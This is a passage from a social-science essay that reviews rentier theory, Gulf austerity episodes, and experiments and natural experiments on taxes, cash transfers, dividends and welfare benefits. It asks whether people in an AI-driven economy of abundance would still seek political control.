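Rentier theory also predicts when people will want representation. Morrison distinguishes two versions of this prediction, one that people want it when taxes are high and another that they want it when they get too little for their taxes. He notes that cross-country tests published in 2004 supported only the second. Gulf citizens were now paying more and getting less, so on either version they should have wanted more of a say.

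| Country | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Cut allowances for state employees, September 2016 | Anonymous online calls for protest; the king restored the allowances in April 2017 |
| Saudi Arabia | Raised petrol prices and introduced a 5% value added tax, January 2018; tripled the tax in July 2020 | Complaints online, partial compensation in 2018, no large protests |
| Kuwait | Raised petrol prices, September 2016 | A court case and a revolt in parliament; the emir called an election, and opposition candidates won nearly half the seats |
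| Oman | Introduced a 5% value added tax, April 2021, after several years of subsidy cuts | Protests over jobs in May 2021; police used tear gas, then the government promised 32,000 jobs |

Oman comes closest to the pattern that contentment would produce. Its protesters in 2021 wanted work and relief from rising costs more than new political powers. In 2011, though, crowds in the industrial town of Sohar and elsewhere began by demanding jobs and better pay, then also called for the removal of corrupt ministers and a stronger elected council. Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs, dismissed several ministers and gave the council limited legislative powers, but he kept final authority.

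Kuwaitis had a working parliament and used it. This suggests that people elsewhere were calmer partly because they lacked the means to oppose their governments. Saudis, for example, faced a similar rise in petrol prices but had no national election in which to vote against those responsible. The comparison is imperfect because Kuwaitis also had decades of practice opposing their government.

Saudi Arabia is the most puzzling of the four cases. The king retreated from spending cuts in April 2017, a day after the date activists had set for protests, although hardly anyone had gone out. Either he feared anger he couldn't see in the streets, or the oil price had recovered enough for him to be generous. The government made no comparable retreat from later, larger cuts. By then it had set up monthly cash payments for lower- and middle-income households, so the losses were smaller than the headline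 figures suggest. It had also opened cinemas and let women drive, and many young Saudis liked the changes.

Jim Krane, who studies energy policy in the Gulf, has pointed to repression as the other half of the explanation. The monarchies withdrew benefits that scholars had thought politically untouchable, gave no new political rights in exchange, and became more repressive as they did so. In Saudi Arabia the authorities arrested prominent clerics and writers in September 2017 and campaigners for women's rights the following May. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* (2023) quotes Steffen Hertog, who sees a possible new social contract that rulers impose from above "under a heightened level of repression".

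These episodes count against the simplest form of rentier theory, in which citizens stay quiet only while the state pays and demand representation when it stops. The Saudi state taxed its citizens without giving them representation, and they did not rebel. The episodes are weaker evidence against the idea that provision pacifies, because most Saudis remained fairly comfortable throughout, and nobody has a trustworthy measure of what they said in private. Surveys can at least vary the question of taxes while holding the regime constant, as researchers have done in Algeria.

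### From oil to abundance

Like a Gulf citizen, the woman in the first section lives in a state that can pay her without needing her work. Beblawi's condition that only a few people generate the wealth fits her society even better than it fit Kuwait. But his other main condition is that the wealth comes from abroad, which might not be true in her case. This is one reason Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with rentier states.

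Gulf states also have few citizens. Kuwait has about 1.5 million, which makes it cheaper to pay everybody and easier to watch them. Saudi Arabia, with nearly 19 million, has had to give less per head. Very cheap AI labour could let a country of any size afford generous payments, and very cheap surveillance could make a large population easier to watch.

People still do the work in oil states, and this is the hardest difference to adjust for when comparing them with a society that lives on the output of machines. Migrants build the roads and clean the houses, and an employer or the state can send them home if they strike. Citizens therefore have little leverage from their labour, but they have privileges that millions of migrants lack. They see migrants every day, and may be reluctant to risk the order that gives them this higher status. A population supported by machines would have nobody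 beneath it to compare itself with, unless it created new ranks of its own.

Many Gulf citizens also work, mostly for the state. They staff its offices and much of its army, so rulers still depend on some of their own people to carry out orders and have reason to maintain tolerable relations with the rest. Bahrain's rulers, who did not trust their Shia majority with weapons, recruited police from Pakistan and other countries instead. A government that could automate its offices and police would not need citizens or foreign recruits to do this work.

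## Experiments on taxes, benefits and political demands

In a draft of *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, Kubinec and Milner (2022) point out that measuring oil's effect on Saudi politics would require comparing Saudi Arabia with an otherwise identical country that had no oil. They add that Singapore, another rich autocracy, is a poor substitute because it differs from Saudi Arabia in many ways besides oil.

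Figures for whole countries also hide opposing reactions within them. If a new benefit makes half the population less willing to protest and the other half more willing by the same amount, the number of protesters may stay the same. A researcher who looks only at that number will conclude that the benefit had no political effect. Social scientists call this the ecological inference problem, the difficulty of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals.

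An experiment can avoid both difficulties. Researchers pick people at random, change one thing for them, and compare them with others who live under the same government at the same time. If people who learn about a benefit then answer differently from people who don't, the police can't explain the difference, because both groups face the same police. But experiments are limited to small changes, since a researcher can give people information or a few dollars but not oil wealth or an income for life.

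### Telling people what the state gives them

In February 2019, Algerians began marching every week against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who wanted a fifth term. Their movement, the Hirak, forced him out, but the army and its allies stayed in power. Algeria sells oil and gas, and its government keeps fuel cheap and taxes low. In 2011 it also raised spending on food subsidies, which seems to have helped contain an earlier round of protests.

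From April to July 2019, Kubinec and Milner (2024), in the published version of *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, surveyed 9,721 Algerians whom they had recruited through Facebook advertisements. (The draft of 2022 used a sample of 5,968.) They asked people how much they had spent in the past year on petrol, taxis or goods subject to value added tax. Randomly chosen respondents then read what they would probably have spent in Tunisia, a neighbour with little oil, which the text described as a democracy:

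| Spending in Algeria | Equivalent in Tunisia |
|---|---|
| 100 dinars on petrol | 200 dinars |
| 100 dinars on taxis | 117 dinars |
| 3 dinars of tax on 100 dinars of goods | 7 dinars of tax |

Another 997 people read only that oil's share of government revenue had risen from 34% to 40%. A control group of 2,439 read none of this.

Kubinec and Milner registered in advance their prediction that the information would make people more favourable to the regime in both attitude and action, as we would also expect if provision pacifies people. They were right about attitudes. People who read any of the messages rated the government's performance on matters including jobs, health care, corruption and stability about 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

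But on average their willingness to join a street protest in the next three months did not detectably change. They became slightly more willing to complain to an official, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The researchers calculated that the sample was large enough to detect quite small effects, so the study probably didn't miss a large one. They also point out that people can value what their institutions provide and still want those institutions to represent them better.

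The messages about fuel and tax affected richer and poorer respondents in opposite ways, which is not visible in the average. They lowered willingness to protest by nearly 2 points among the richest respondents and made the poorest much more willing. Closer to the middle of the wealth scale, the effects ranged from about +1 for poorer people to about −1 for richer ones. The improvement in the government's ratings also came mainly from the wealthy.

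Kubinec and Milner suggest that the two groups reacted differently because they wanted different things from the Hirak. Wealthier respondents were more likely to choose democracy and an end to corruption as its goals, and poorer ones to choose higher wages and jobs. The wealthy may not have considered that a new regime could cost them their cheap petrol until the survey raised the possibility. The same figures may have reminded the poor how little of the oil money reached them.

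Part of the split between rich and poor could have arisen because richer people tended to read about larger benefits. Someone who had spent 100,000 dinars on petrol learned that he had saved another 100,000, whereas someone who had spent 5,000 learned that he had saved 5,000. That can't be the whole explanation, because rich and poor also responded differently to the message about oil revenue, which mentioned no personal savings. Kubinec and Milner had not registered the comparison by wealth in advance, and they call it exploratory.

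The change among the wealthy also doesn't show that they were content without a say. The text paired cheap petrol with dictatorship and expensive petrol with democracy, so a person who wanted both elections and low prices learned that Tunisians had to choose between them. Some may have decided that they couldn't afford to protest. In an AI-run economy rich enough to pay for comfort under any government, people would have less reason to fear having to choose, unless the rulers could make the payments depend on obedience.

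The experiment has other limits. It changed what people knew about their benefits, not the benefits themselves. Saying that one will protest is also much easier than protesting. The advertisements asked for opinions about the protests, so they probably attracted people with an unusual interest in politics. Over-65s made up 0.3% of the sample but 7.6% of the population in the census. Kubinec and Milner reweighted their results by age, sex and district, but that can't correct for political interest. With that caveat, more than 80% of respondents said they would support democracy even if it meant opposing the regime, so years of subsidies had not removed the wish for democracy in this group.

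### Making people pay

Rentier theory also claims, conversely, that people who pay taxes watch their government more closely. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 adults in Blora, a poor farming district in Java that expected large revenues from oil and gas. She compared taxes with windfalls, meaning money that a government receives without taxing its citizens, and found that taxes produced stronger demands for accountability. Kubinec and Milner wrongly summarise her study as showing that people in resource-rich areas demanded more accountability after a discovery of resources.

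All participants earned a small sum for taking part. The windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, about $1 or half a day's farm wages. The tax group received 14,000 and gave 4,000 back as a simulated tax, so both groups ended up with the same amount. Canvassers then laid out money on a board to show where the district government got its income. They stressed natural resources and transfers from the central government for the windfall group, and taxes for the tax group.

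Afterwards, 81% of the tax group wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76% of the windfall group. Paler also gave everyone a postcard to either express satisfaction with the government or ask it to do better. To return it, they had to walk to a mailbox, on average about ten minutes away. Just under 80% of each group did so, which means the small tax slightly increased interest in the budget but didn't make people more likely to send the postcard.

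Paler then told half of each group that only about 30% of the budget went directly on programmes and services for citizens, much less than they had believed. The table shows how this affected the two groups. The last column gives the share of people who sent a critical postcard minus the share who sent a satisfied one.

| Group | Told about spending? | Wanted to learn more about the budget | Critical minus satisfied postcards |
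|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall | No | 73% | 71 points |
| Tax | No | 77% | 77 points |
| Windfall | Yes | 79% | 78 points |
| Tax | Yes | 85% | 75 points |

Learning about the spending raised interest in the budget by more than the tax did. It also closed the gap in criticism, so people who had paid nothing objected to misused money about as much as people who had paid. A population living on benefits might therefore monitor its government reasonably well if the government published its accounts or someone else obtained them.

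Other researchers later reran the analysis with Paler's data and code. They reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately, according to the entry on *Keeping the Public Purse* in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts. Rerunning the analysis checks the calculations but doesn't show whether people outside Blora would respond the same way.

In a study published in 2020, Jonathan Weigel examined a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then recorded who attended town hall meetings with the government or submitted an evaluation of its work. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely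 to do at least one of these, an increase of roughly a third.

Attending a meeting takes an evening, so attendance is better evidence of a demand for control than a survey answer. But most owners in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid the tax, so the collector's visit may have mattered more than the loss of money. Perhaps the visit persuaded people that the provincial government worked and was worth talking to. If so, the finding would be less relevant to an AI-run state, whose competence nobody would doubt.

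### Why a tax might make people angry

The political scientist Lucy Martin ran laboratory games in Uganda in which players could pay to punish a leader who misused public money. Taxation raised their willingness to punish by 12% overall, and by 30% among the group with the most experience of paying taxes. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one would enjoy gaining it.

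Suppose a woman earns $10 and minds each dollar lost twice as much as she enjoys each dollar gained. The government takes $4 in tax. An honest leader returns all of it in services, which leaves her where she started, but a corrupt one returns only $1, so she loses $3, which feels as bad as $6. If the same $4 comes from oil, she gains $4 under the honest leader and $1 under the corrupt one. The corrupt leader still steals $3, but the theft feels like only $3 because she never had the money. If punishing him costs her $4, and she does it only when the theft feels larger than that, she will punish him for stealing her taxes but not for stealing the oil money.

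People feel a loss when they get less than they have come to expect, and a tax is only one way to cause that. After ten years of monthly payments, the woman in the running example would probably treat the money as her income and resent any cut. But she would then be monitoring the size of the payment, and might take no interest in who decides what AI systems may do.

### When people already think the money is theirs

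In *Taxation without Representation*, De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues report a different result from experiments on large, representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. They asked people to take action to monitor how the government spent taxes, oil revenue or foreign aid. About half signed petitions and donated money to scrutinise spending from each source, and people were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil revenue or aid.

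The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, suggests two reasons why the demands are equal. Many people in developing countries pay value added tax as part of the price of goods and may hardly notice it. They may also feel strongly that all public money is theirs, including money they never paid in. De la Cuesta and Milner also found no evidence that foreign aid by itself provokes more demands than oil.

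In *Owning It*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) turned the second reason into a theory. They argue that feeling ownership over public money makes people expect more from their government and leads them to make expressive demands for accountability, which voice disapproval and need not aim at a particular result. In support, they report experiments in Uganda and Ghana, including one in a nationally representative survey of Ugandans, in which people who felt more ownership made more demands.

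A sense of ownership could reconcile the conflicting findings on taxes. In Blora, the tax group came to believe that taxes made up more of the district's budget, and Paler traced the group's greater interest partly to stronger feelings of ownership. If Ghanaians and Ugandans already felt that oil and aid belonged to them, a tax would have added little to that feeling. Alvarado (2024) draws on this research to hypothesize that governments or others could create a sense of ownership without taxing anyone. The ownership explanation is attractive, but it was devised after some of the results it explains.

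### Tax, ownership and fairness

The Algerian findings suggest that protest may also depend on whether people think the state shares its money fairly. The poorer respondents became more willing to protest without paying tax or losing anything. Kubinec and Milner also cite survey evidence that citizens of the rich Gulf states are unhappy with how their governments provide for them when they see it as corrupt or unequal.

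These causes lead to different predictions for a state that pays everyone and taxes nobody. Suppose the woman in the example receives $2,000 a month. The table shows how closely she would watch the government if each cause were the only one at work.

| Cause of watchfulness | The payment is a gift | It is an equal share of a common fund | It is a share of the fund, but others get more |
|---|---|---|---|
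| Paying tax | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Feeling that the money is hers | Hardly at all | Closely | Closely |
| Thinking that the shares are unfair | Depends on what others get | Hardly at all | Closely |

The evidence for taxation is mixed. Studies in Blora, Kananga and Martin's laboratory found effects, but the larger studies in Ghana and Uganda did not. The evidence for ownership is more consistent, although it comes largely from one group of researchers in two countries. The evidence for fairness comes mostly from an exploratory analysis of one survey. If fairness were the main cause, a government that paid everybody the same would remove the grievance and much of the pressure for a say.

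### A dividend or a gift

If the ownership theory is right, the way a government describes its payments could affect how people behave politically. People would tend to be thankful for a monthly sum presented as the ruler's generosity, but if the government presented the same sum as their share of a fund that all citizens own, as Alaska does with its oil money, they would be more likely to ask who manages the fund and what happened to the rest.

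A state could go further and show people the full payment before taxing it. The economist Martin Sandbu proposed in 2006 that oil states credit each citizen with a share of resource revenue and then tax it. Instead of receiving $2,000, the woman would see $3,000 arrive and $1,000 leave. She and the government would each have as much as before. By Sandbu's reasoning, she would now care more about what the government did with the $1,000, provided the deduction was visible, which value added tax usually is not. But the deduction would give her no leverage, because she couldn't refuse it as a nineteenth-century merchant could refuse to pay his taxes. An automated system would make the deduction before the money reached her.

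Rulers have some reason to present benefits as gifts, but people may not keep seeing them that way. Okruhlik found that people in Saudi Arabia came to regard the state's benefits as a right. Receiving a benefit repeatedly may make people feel it belongs to them, even if the government never intended that.

Applying these experiments to a society of material abundance goes well beyond the data. Participants spent minutes or hours with a message, a game or a few dollars, and most of them were far from rich. Petitions and postcards about public spending also measure a fairly narrow demand. A person could strongly defend her dividend and leave every other decision to an AI system. Legal ownership doesn't guarantee attention either, since small shareholders in American companies don't vote most of their shares.

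In a closer test, researchers would give people a generous payment for many years, calling it a dividend for half of them and a grant for the rest. They would also have to offer both groups a binding vote on something other than the payment and count who voted.

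## Welfare states, pensions and cash grants

Welfare states have unintentionally run parts of such a trial, though nobody has run a full one. They have paid pensioners for decades, changed the rules for some recipients but not others, and occasionally allocated benefits by lottery. The recipients live in democracies, so fear explains much less of their behavior than it does in the Gulf, and researchers can often check whether they voted.

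### Loyalty in exchange for security

*Legitimation Crisis* (1973), by Jürgen Habermas, sets out the best-known theory of how a welfare state keeps its citizens quiet. Once a government manages the economy, he argued, it can no longer blame the market for unemployment or slums, so it needs citizens to accept its decisions as legitimate. But citizens who took a real part in those decisions might interfere with private investment. The government therefore needs their loyalty without their participation. Elections provide that loyalty as long as people practise what Habermas called civic privatism, in which they mostly stay out of politics, devote themselves to career, family and leisure, and expect money, free time and security in return.

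Habermas thought this exchange was unstable. Rewards have to keep up with expectations, so loyalty is at risk whenever the economy falters or people start to want things that money can't buy. Government planning also leads people to question things they used to take for granted. His example was the school curriculum. Few parents argue about lessons that have always been the same, but once officials redesign them, parents can ask why the officials chose that design. Privatism also depends on older habits, such as a religious work ethic and deference to authority, which capitalism erodes and governments can't create.

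Habermas also noticed that a growing number of people, including students, pensioners and benefit claimants, did not live by selling their labour, and he expected the market to influence their outlook less. A society without paid work would take this much further. Its members would have more income, leisure and security than anyone in 1973, but they would have no careers, which were a large part of the private life that kept people out of politics. We can't tell from Habermas's theory whether family and leisure alone would be enough to keep them out.

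In the essays collected as *Contradictions of the Welfare State* (1984), the sociologist Claus Offe, a former assistant to Habermas, argued that capitalism cannot coexist with the welfare state but also cannot exist without it. Benefits let workers refuse bad jobs, and the taxes that fund them discourage investment. Yet without public schools, housing and health care, employers would lack a usable workforce and face much harsher conflict with workers. Offe also argued that because claimants had to prove both that they were needy and that they were deserving by the standards of the day, the state was in effect exchanging money for submission to a moral order.

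Automation would remove much of Offe's contradiction. A state funded by the output of machines would not have to worry that generous benefits made people unwilling to work, and could perhaps keep paying those benefits indefinitely. Private owners of the machines could still threaten to invest elsewhere. In any case, the general crisis both men feared did not happen. Western European governments trimmed some benefits in the 1980s and voters replaced some governments, but the welfare states survived.

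The political scientist David Easton drew a distinction that makes such theories easier to test. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), he separated specific support, which people give in return for results they like, from diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill towards the political system that helps them accept results they dislike. A pensioner who backs the government because it raised her pension is giving specific support. If she still accepts the authority of parliament and the courts after the next government cuts her pension, she is also giving diffuse support. The loyalty Habermas described should be mostly specific, so it should weaken when benefits are cut. Easton later suggested that years of good results can build diffuse support too, which complicates the test. Neither kind of support shows how much control a person wants, since someone can be devoted to a constitution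 and still use every right it gives her.

### Benefits that make people active

Habermas expected benefits to help keep people out of politics. American research on policy feedback, the effect of a policy on later politics, has found that benefits can also lead people to take part.

Older Americans are the clearest case of welfare benefits making people more politically active. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Louise Campbell showed that they were not especially active in the early 1950s, when Social Security, the federal pension, was still small. As it grew, they became the most politically active age group. The pension gave them an income and, by letting them retire, more free time. It also gave them a shared interest in federal decisions and made them worth recruiting for organisations such as AARP, the largest pensioners' group.

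Campbell found that poorer pensioners, who depended most on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to write to officials, give money or vote with the programme in mind. This reverses the usual pattern, in which richer people take part more in every kind of political activity. Letters to Congress also surged when politicians threatened the programme, as in the early 1980s.

Like the woman in the running example, these people had a secure income and no employer, and they did not retreat into private life. But much of their activity was defensive. In 1988 Congress added cover for catastrophic illness to Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, and charged better-off pensioners a surtax to pay for it. Pensioners objected furiously. Some surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful congressman, who got out and hurried away on foot. Congress repealed most of the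 law in 1989. The bargaining view would also predict this outcome, because the pensioners wanted their money back and had enough votes to get it.

Suzanne Mettler's *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005) reports an effect that is harder to explain as self-interest. The GI Bill of 1944 paid for 7.8 million American veterans of the Second World War to study or train. Mettler surveyed veterans half a century later and found that those who had used the benefit had joined about 50% more civic organisations after the war than comparable veterans who hadn't, and had been more active in politics. Their studies were over by the time they took part, so they had no benefit left to defend. Mettler argues that they took part because officials had treated them with respect, as people who had earned the benefit, and because they felt they owed something in return.

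Veterans who chose to study may already have been more inclined to join civic groups, and colleges teach skills that are useful in politics. Many Black veterans in the South never got the same chance. So the GI Bill shows what education can do when the government provides it respectfully, and such a program is quite different from a monthly payment.

Joe Soss's *Lessons of Welfare* (1999) compared people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a means-tested benefit that went mostly to single mothers, with people on disability insurance, which covered workers who had paid into it. AFDC claimants answered to a caseworker who could summon them, ask about their private lives and stop their money. They concluded that complaining was useless or dangerous. Disability claimants dealt with an office that usually responded when they raised a problem. Both groups assumed that the rest of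 government worked like the office they knew. AFDC recipients were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while disability recipients were not.

At the welfare office, the mothers had learned what this report calls resignation. They doubted that anyone would listen, even though Soss found that they rated their own political abilities higher than other citizens rated theirs, because they were proud of having mastered a difficult system. Mothers who had also taken part in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a role in running it, were more hopeful about government and more involved.

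A benefit can also be so well hidden that people hardly notice it. In *The Submerged State* (2011), Mettler reported that 60% of Americans who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. About 25% of people who had received food stamps said the same. People are unlikely to defend a benefit they haven't noticed, or to ask who controls it. An administration that quietly kept the price of food and electricity close to zero might therefore attract much less scrutiny than one that sent everybody a cheque.

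### The same money without the conditions

Recipients of AFDC and disability insurance dealt with different offices, but they also differed in other ways, most obviously in their work history. A Finnish government experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the rules. In January 2017 the government chose 2,000 unemployed people at random and for two years replaced their unemployment benefit with an unconditional €560 a month, about the same amount. They no longer had to look for work to receive it, and they kept it if they found a job.

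Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, checked electronic voting registers for 655 of the unemployed Finns who received the unconditional payment and 53,867 who did not. In the municipal elections of April 2017, 36% of the comparison group voted, and the payment raised turnout by 2.9 percentage points. The standard error was 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.0, and an average effect of zero is still possible. The evidence is firmer for people whose age, education and similar traits gave them a middling chance of voting. Their turnout rose by 6.5 points and was still 4.9 points higher at the national election of 2019, after the payments had ended.

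Extra income does not seem to be the reason. Turnout rose by 5.4 percentage points among recipients who stayed out of work for most of the year and were therefore no richer than before. It did not detectably rise among those who found jobs and kept the payment on top of their wages, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. In a separate survey, which only 28% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, recipients trusted parliament and politicians more than the comparison group did and felt more able to influence social issues.

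This evidence fits Soss's account better than Tocqueville's. People who received money with fewer conditions did not become more passive, and some probably voted more. The experiment provides little evidence about abundance, because €560 a month is modest even in a country that also helps with rent.

Sweden and Denmark have welfare states as generous as Finland's, and about 84% of voters turned out in both countries' national elections of 2022. This refutes the claim that a welfare state must make its citizens politically passive, but it proves little more. Swedish turnout was already about 83% in 1948, before the country had built most of its welfare state. Nordic countries also have automatic voter registration, proportional representation and strong unions. And most Nordic adults have jobs. In the areas that Hirvonen and colleagues studied, 63% of employed people voted, compared with 36%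 of the unemployed. Some of this gap must reflect differences in age and education, but it shows that turnout can be high nationally and still be low among people who live on state support.

### Money from a charity and money from a government

The largest test of cash itself took place in the United States. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a charity gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, tax-free, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments had no detectable effect on political participation or engagement. The estimates rule out an effect as large as the usual gap in turnout between people whose incomes differ by that much. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either.

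In interviews, too, recipients almost universally said that the money had not changed their participation, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary by the organisation behind the study. One recipient had given up on politics because she valued her "personal peace" more than anything going on outside. People in the comparison group gave similar reasons for staying out of politics, so the money had not caused this apparent civic privatism.

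The results support neither theory about what comfort does to people. An extra $12,000 a year made recipients neither quieter nor more eager for a say. Some evidence suggested that they came to see work as more important, including as a condition for getting government help. But the payments lasted only three years, recipients knew they would stop, and most were still far from comfortable. Recipients also had no reason to watch the government more closely or to thank it, because the money did not come from the government. They did become slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had no role in the payments, and OpenResearch suggests that this was because they were in a better mood.

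In Oregon, the benefit did come from the government. In 2008 the state held a lottery among uninsured, low-income adults for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (Baicker and Finkelstein, 2019) compared the voting records of winners and losers. It found that Medicaid raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7%, and by 18% among men. These are relative increases from a fairly low starting rate, not percentage points. The paper found no sign of the increase in later elections, up to the 2010 midterms.

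Voter registration may explain the extra voting. Federal law requires offices that handle Medicaid applications to offer people a registration form, and the increase seems to have come more from new registrations than from people already on the rolls. The insurance continued, but the form was offered only once. If registration is the explanation, the lottery shows how much paperwork affects voting and provides almost no evidence about gratitude or the wish for a say.

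The best evidence on gratitude comes from Uruguay. After a severe economic crisis, a left-wing coalition took office in March 2005 and started PANES, a temporary programme for the poorest households. Its main payment was worth about $70 a month, more than half the income applicants had reported. Of the 188,671 households that applied, 102,353 received it, nearly a tenth of the country. Officials used a score based on household characteristics, such as housing and schooling, to decide who qualified. Families just below the cut-off got the money and families just above it did not, but the two groups were otherwise almost identical.

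Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, used this accident of scoring to measure the effect. Beneficiaries were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and they still preferred it after the programme had ended. If the payments had simply bought their loyalty, it should have ended when the payments did. Manacorda and colleagues can't rule out plain gratitude, but they think voters had learned which party would look after people like them in future.

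In Easton's terms this is specific support, and a swing of that size could decide an election if enough people received the money. It gives some support to Mureithi's (2026) warning in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that technology companies could use a guaranteed income to win acceptance while ownership stays in a few hands. But poor Uruguayans who rewarded a party that helped them were still using their political power, and the study did not measure whether they wanted more of it.

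### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid all its residents an equal dividend each year since 1982, though it has also cut the amount. The Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, sends the money about a month before election day. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, find that larger dividends bring more people to the polls. In elections for governor, a 10% increase, or $190, raises turnout by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among the young and the poor. Their survey data suggest that larger dividends make voters less apathetic.

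Surprisingly, $190 had an effect that $36,000 over three years did not. The most likely reason is that Alaskan politicians control the dividend. A cheque in October reminds people just before they vote that the state government pays the dividend and could cut it. No election could have changed what the charity paid. In the formula *pB − C + D*, the dividend would raise *B*, the difference the result makes to the voter.

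The fight over Alaska's dividend began when oil revenue collapsed. The dividend had reached $2,072 before the state reduced it in 2016, according to Route Fifty's *When You Give Alaskans a Universal Basic Income, They Still Keep Working* (2018). Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each resident received $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the law entitled Alaskans to the full amount. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year, like any other spending. Many Alaskans had regarded the dividend as their share of a common fund, but their representatives could reduce it. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025.

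Alaskans fought the dividend cuts mainly through elections. Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had missed. The following summer he vetoed more than $400 million of other spending, including about 40% of the state's funding for its university. Within weeks, his opponents had collected tens of thousands of signatures to remove him from office. The dispute set people who wanted a larger dividend against people who preferred to fund the university. An article on the Robert Schalkenbach Foundation's website argues that the dividend has reduced poverty but "warped the state's politics".

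Every ten years Alaskans vote on whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. In 2022 some supporters promoted a convention as the way to guarantee the dividend, but about 70% of voters rejected it. Opponents had much more campaign money, and they warned that a convention could put the rest of the constitution at risk, including abortion rights. Still, the vote was binding and gave Alaskans an easy way to seek wider control, and most dividend recipients who voted did not want a convention on those terms.

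### Cuts, protest and what protesters want

Cuts in Europe have led to more turbulent protests than cuts in Alaska. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to 2008. The average country had fewer than 1.5 of these events in a year when public spending rose. It had nearly 2 when the government cut spending by at least 1% of GDP, and more than 3 when the cuts reached 5%.

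Governments tend to cut spending in bad times, when people have other reasons to be angry. Ponticelli and Voth found that the link between cuts and unrest remained after they accounted for the state of the economy, though no such adjustment is perfect. They also found that tax rises provoked much less unrest than spending cuts, the opposite of what one would expect if taxation were the main reason people confront their governments. Unrest after cuts was less common where courts and parliaments put tighter limits on the government, perhaps because people there had other ways to object.

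People in the same march may want a benefit restored or a say in future decisions about benefits, and a count of riots doesn't distinguish between these demands. In France, the first demand led to the second within weeks. In early 2023, more than a million people marched on several occasions against raising the pension age from 62 to 64. On 16 March, the government used a constitutional power to pass the law without a final vote in the National Assembly. Crowds gathered in Paris that evening, and many people who had been protesting about pensions were now protesting about the procedure. Opposition members of parliament asked for a referendum, which the Constitutional Council refused.

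In May 2011, a year after Spain's government cut public pay and froze most pensions, protesters occupied the Puerta del Sol in Madrid under the slogan "real democracy now". From the start they demanded a greater political say, including a fairer electoral system and action against corruption, as well as jobs and housing. But more than a fifth of the Spanish workforce was unemployed, so this was hardly a protest by people who were materially comfortable.

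In both countries, the cuts came before the arguments about procedure. This roughly fits Hirschman's account of voice as a response to decline, but it leaves open whether anyone would have raised those arguments under a government that made no cuts. The GI Bill is the main evidence here that good treatment alone can make people more active, though it provided training as well as money.

The two demands also take different measures to satisfy. A government that wanted only to calm its pensioners could fix their payments by a formula without changing who makes any other decision. Congress tried this in 1972 by making Social Security pensions rise automatically with prices. Pensioners mobilised again less than ten years later, because Congress could still rewrite the formula.

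## Who takes part in politics when paid work is gone

The American pensioners who fought Congress over their benefits had stopped working, but many had spent decades in jobs where people hold meetings, write letters and learn whom to ask for what they need. A generation that never had jobs would not get that training. How much this would reduce its participation in politics depends on why some people participate more than others.

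Comfortable people are more active in politics than poor ones, which is a problem for the view that comfort pacifies. In an American survey from 1990, 86% of people with family incomes of at least $75,000 said they had voted in the last presidential election, compared with 52% of those with less than $15,000. The richer group was also more likely to have contacted an official (50% against 25%), given money to a campaign (56% against 6%) and even protested (7% against 3%). *Unequal Citizen Voice and the Broken Promise of American Democracy*, a later work by the political scientists who ran the survey, sums up such gaps by describing the voices of people who are neither affluent nor well educated as "muted or silent".

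Richer people take part in politics more in these figures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if comfort by itself made people politically passive. But the figures don't show that comfort makes people active either, because richer people also tend to have more schooling, more demanding jobs and better-connected friends. Automation could make everyone comfortable while eliminating the jobs.

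### Time, money and civic skills

Earlier studies had used socio-economic status, a mixture of income, education and occupation, to predict who takes part in politics, without explaining why it should matter. Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, approached the problem from the other end and asked why people stay out. Their answer was that people can't take part, don't want to, or have never had an invitation. People who can't take part lack resources, and the paper's resource model has three of these. The researchers measured them, along with the two other ingredients, roughly as follows:

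- **Time:** the hours left in a day after paid work, housework, childcare, study and sleep.
- **Money:** family income.
- **Civic skills:** schooling, command of English, and whether the person had recently written a letter, joined in decisions at a meeting, planned a meeting or given a talk at work, in a club or in church.
- **Motivation:** chiefly interest in politics.
- **Recruitment:** whether anybody had asked the person to take part.

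The questions about letters and meetings record practice, not ability. A person can chair meetings badly for thirty years and still score well.

Leaving out recruitment and background characteristics, the model has this form:

*Activity = a + b₁·Time + b₂·Money + b₃·Skills + b₄·Interest + other terms*

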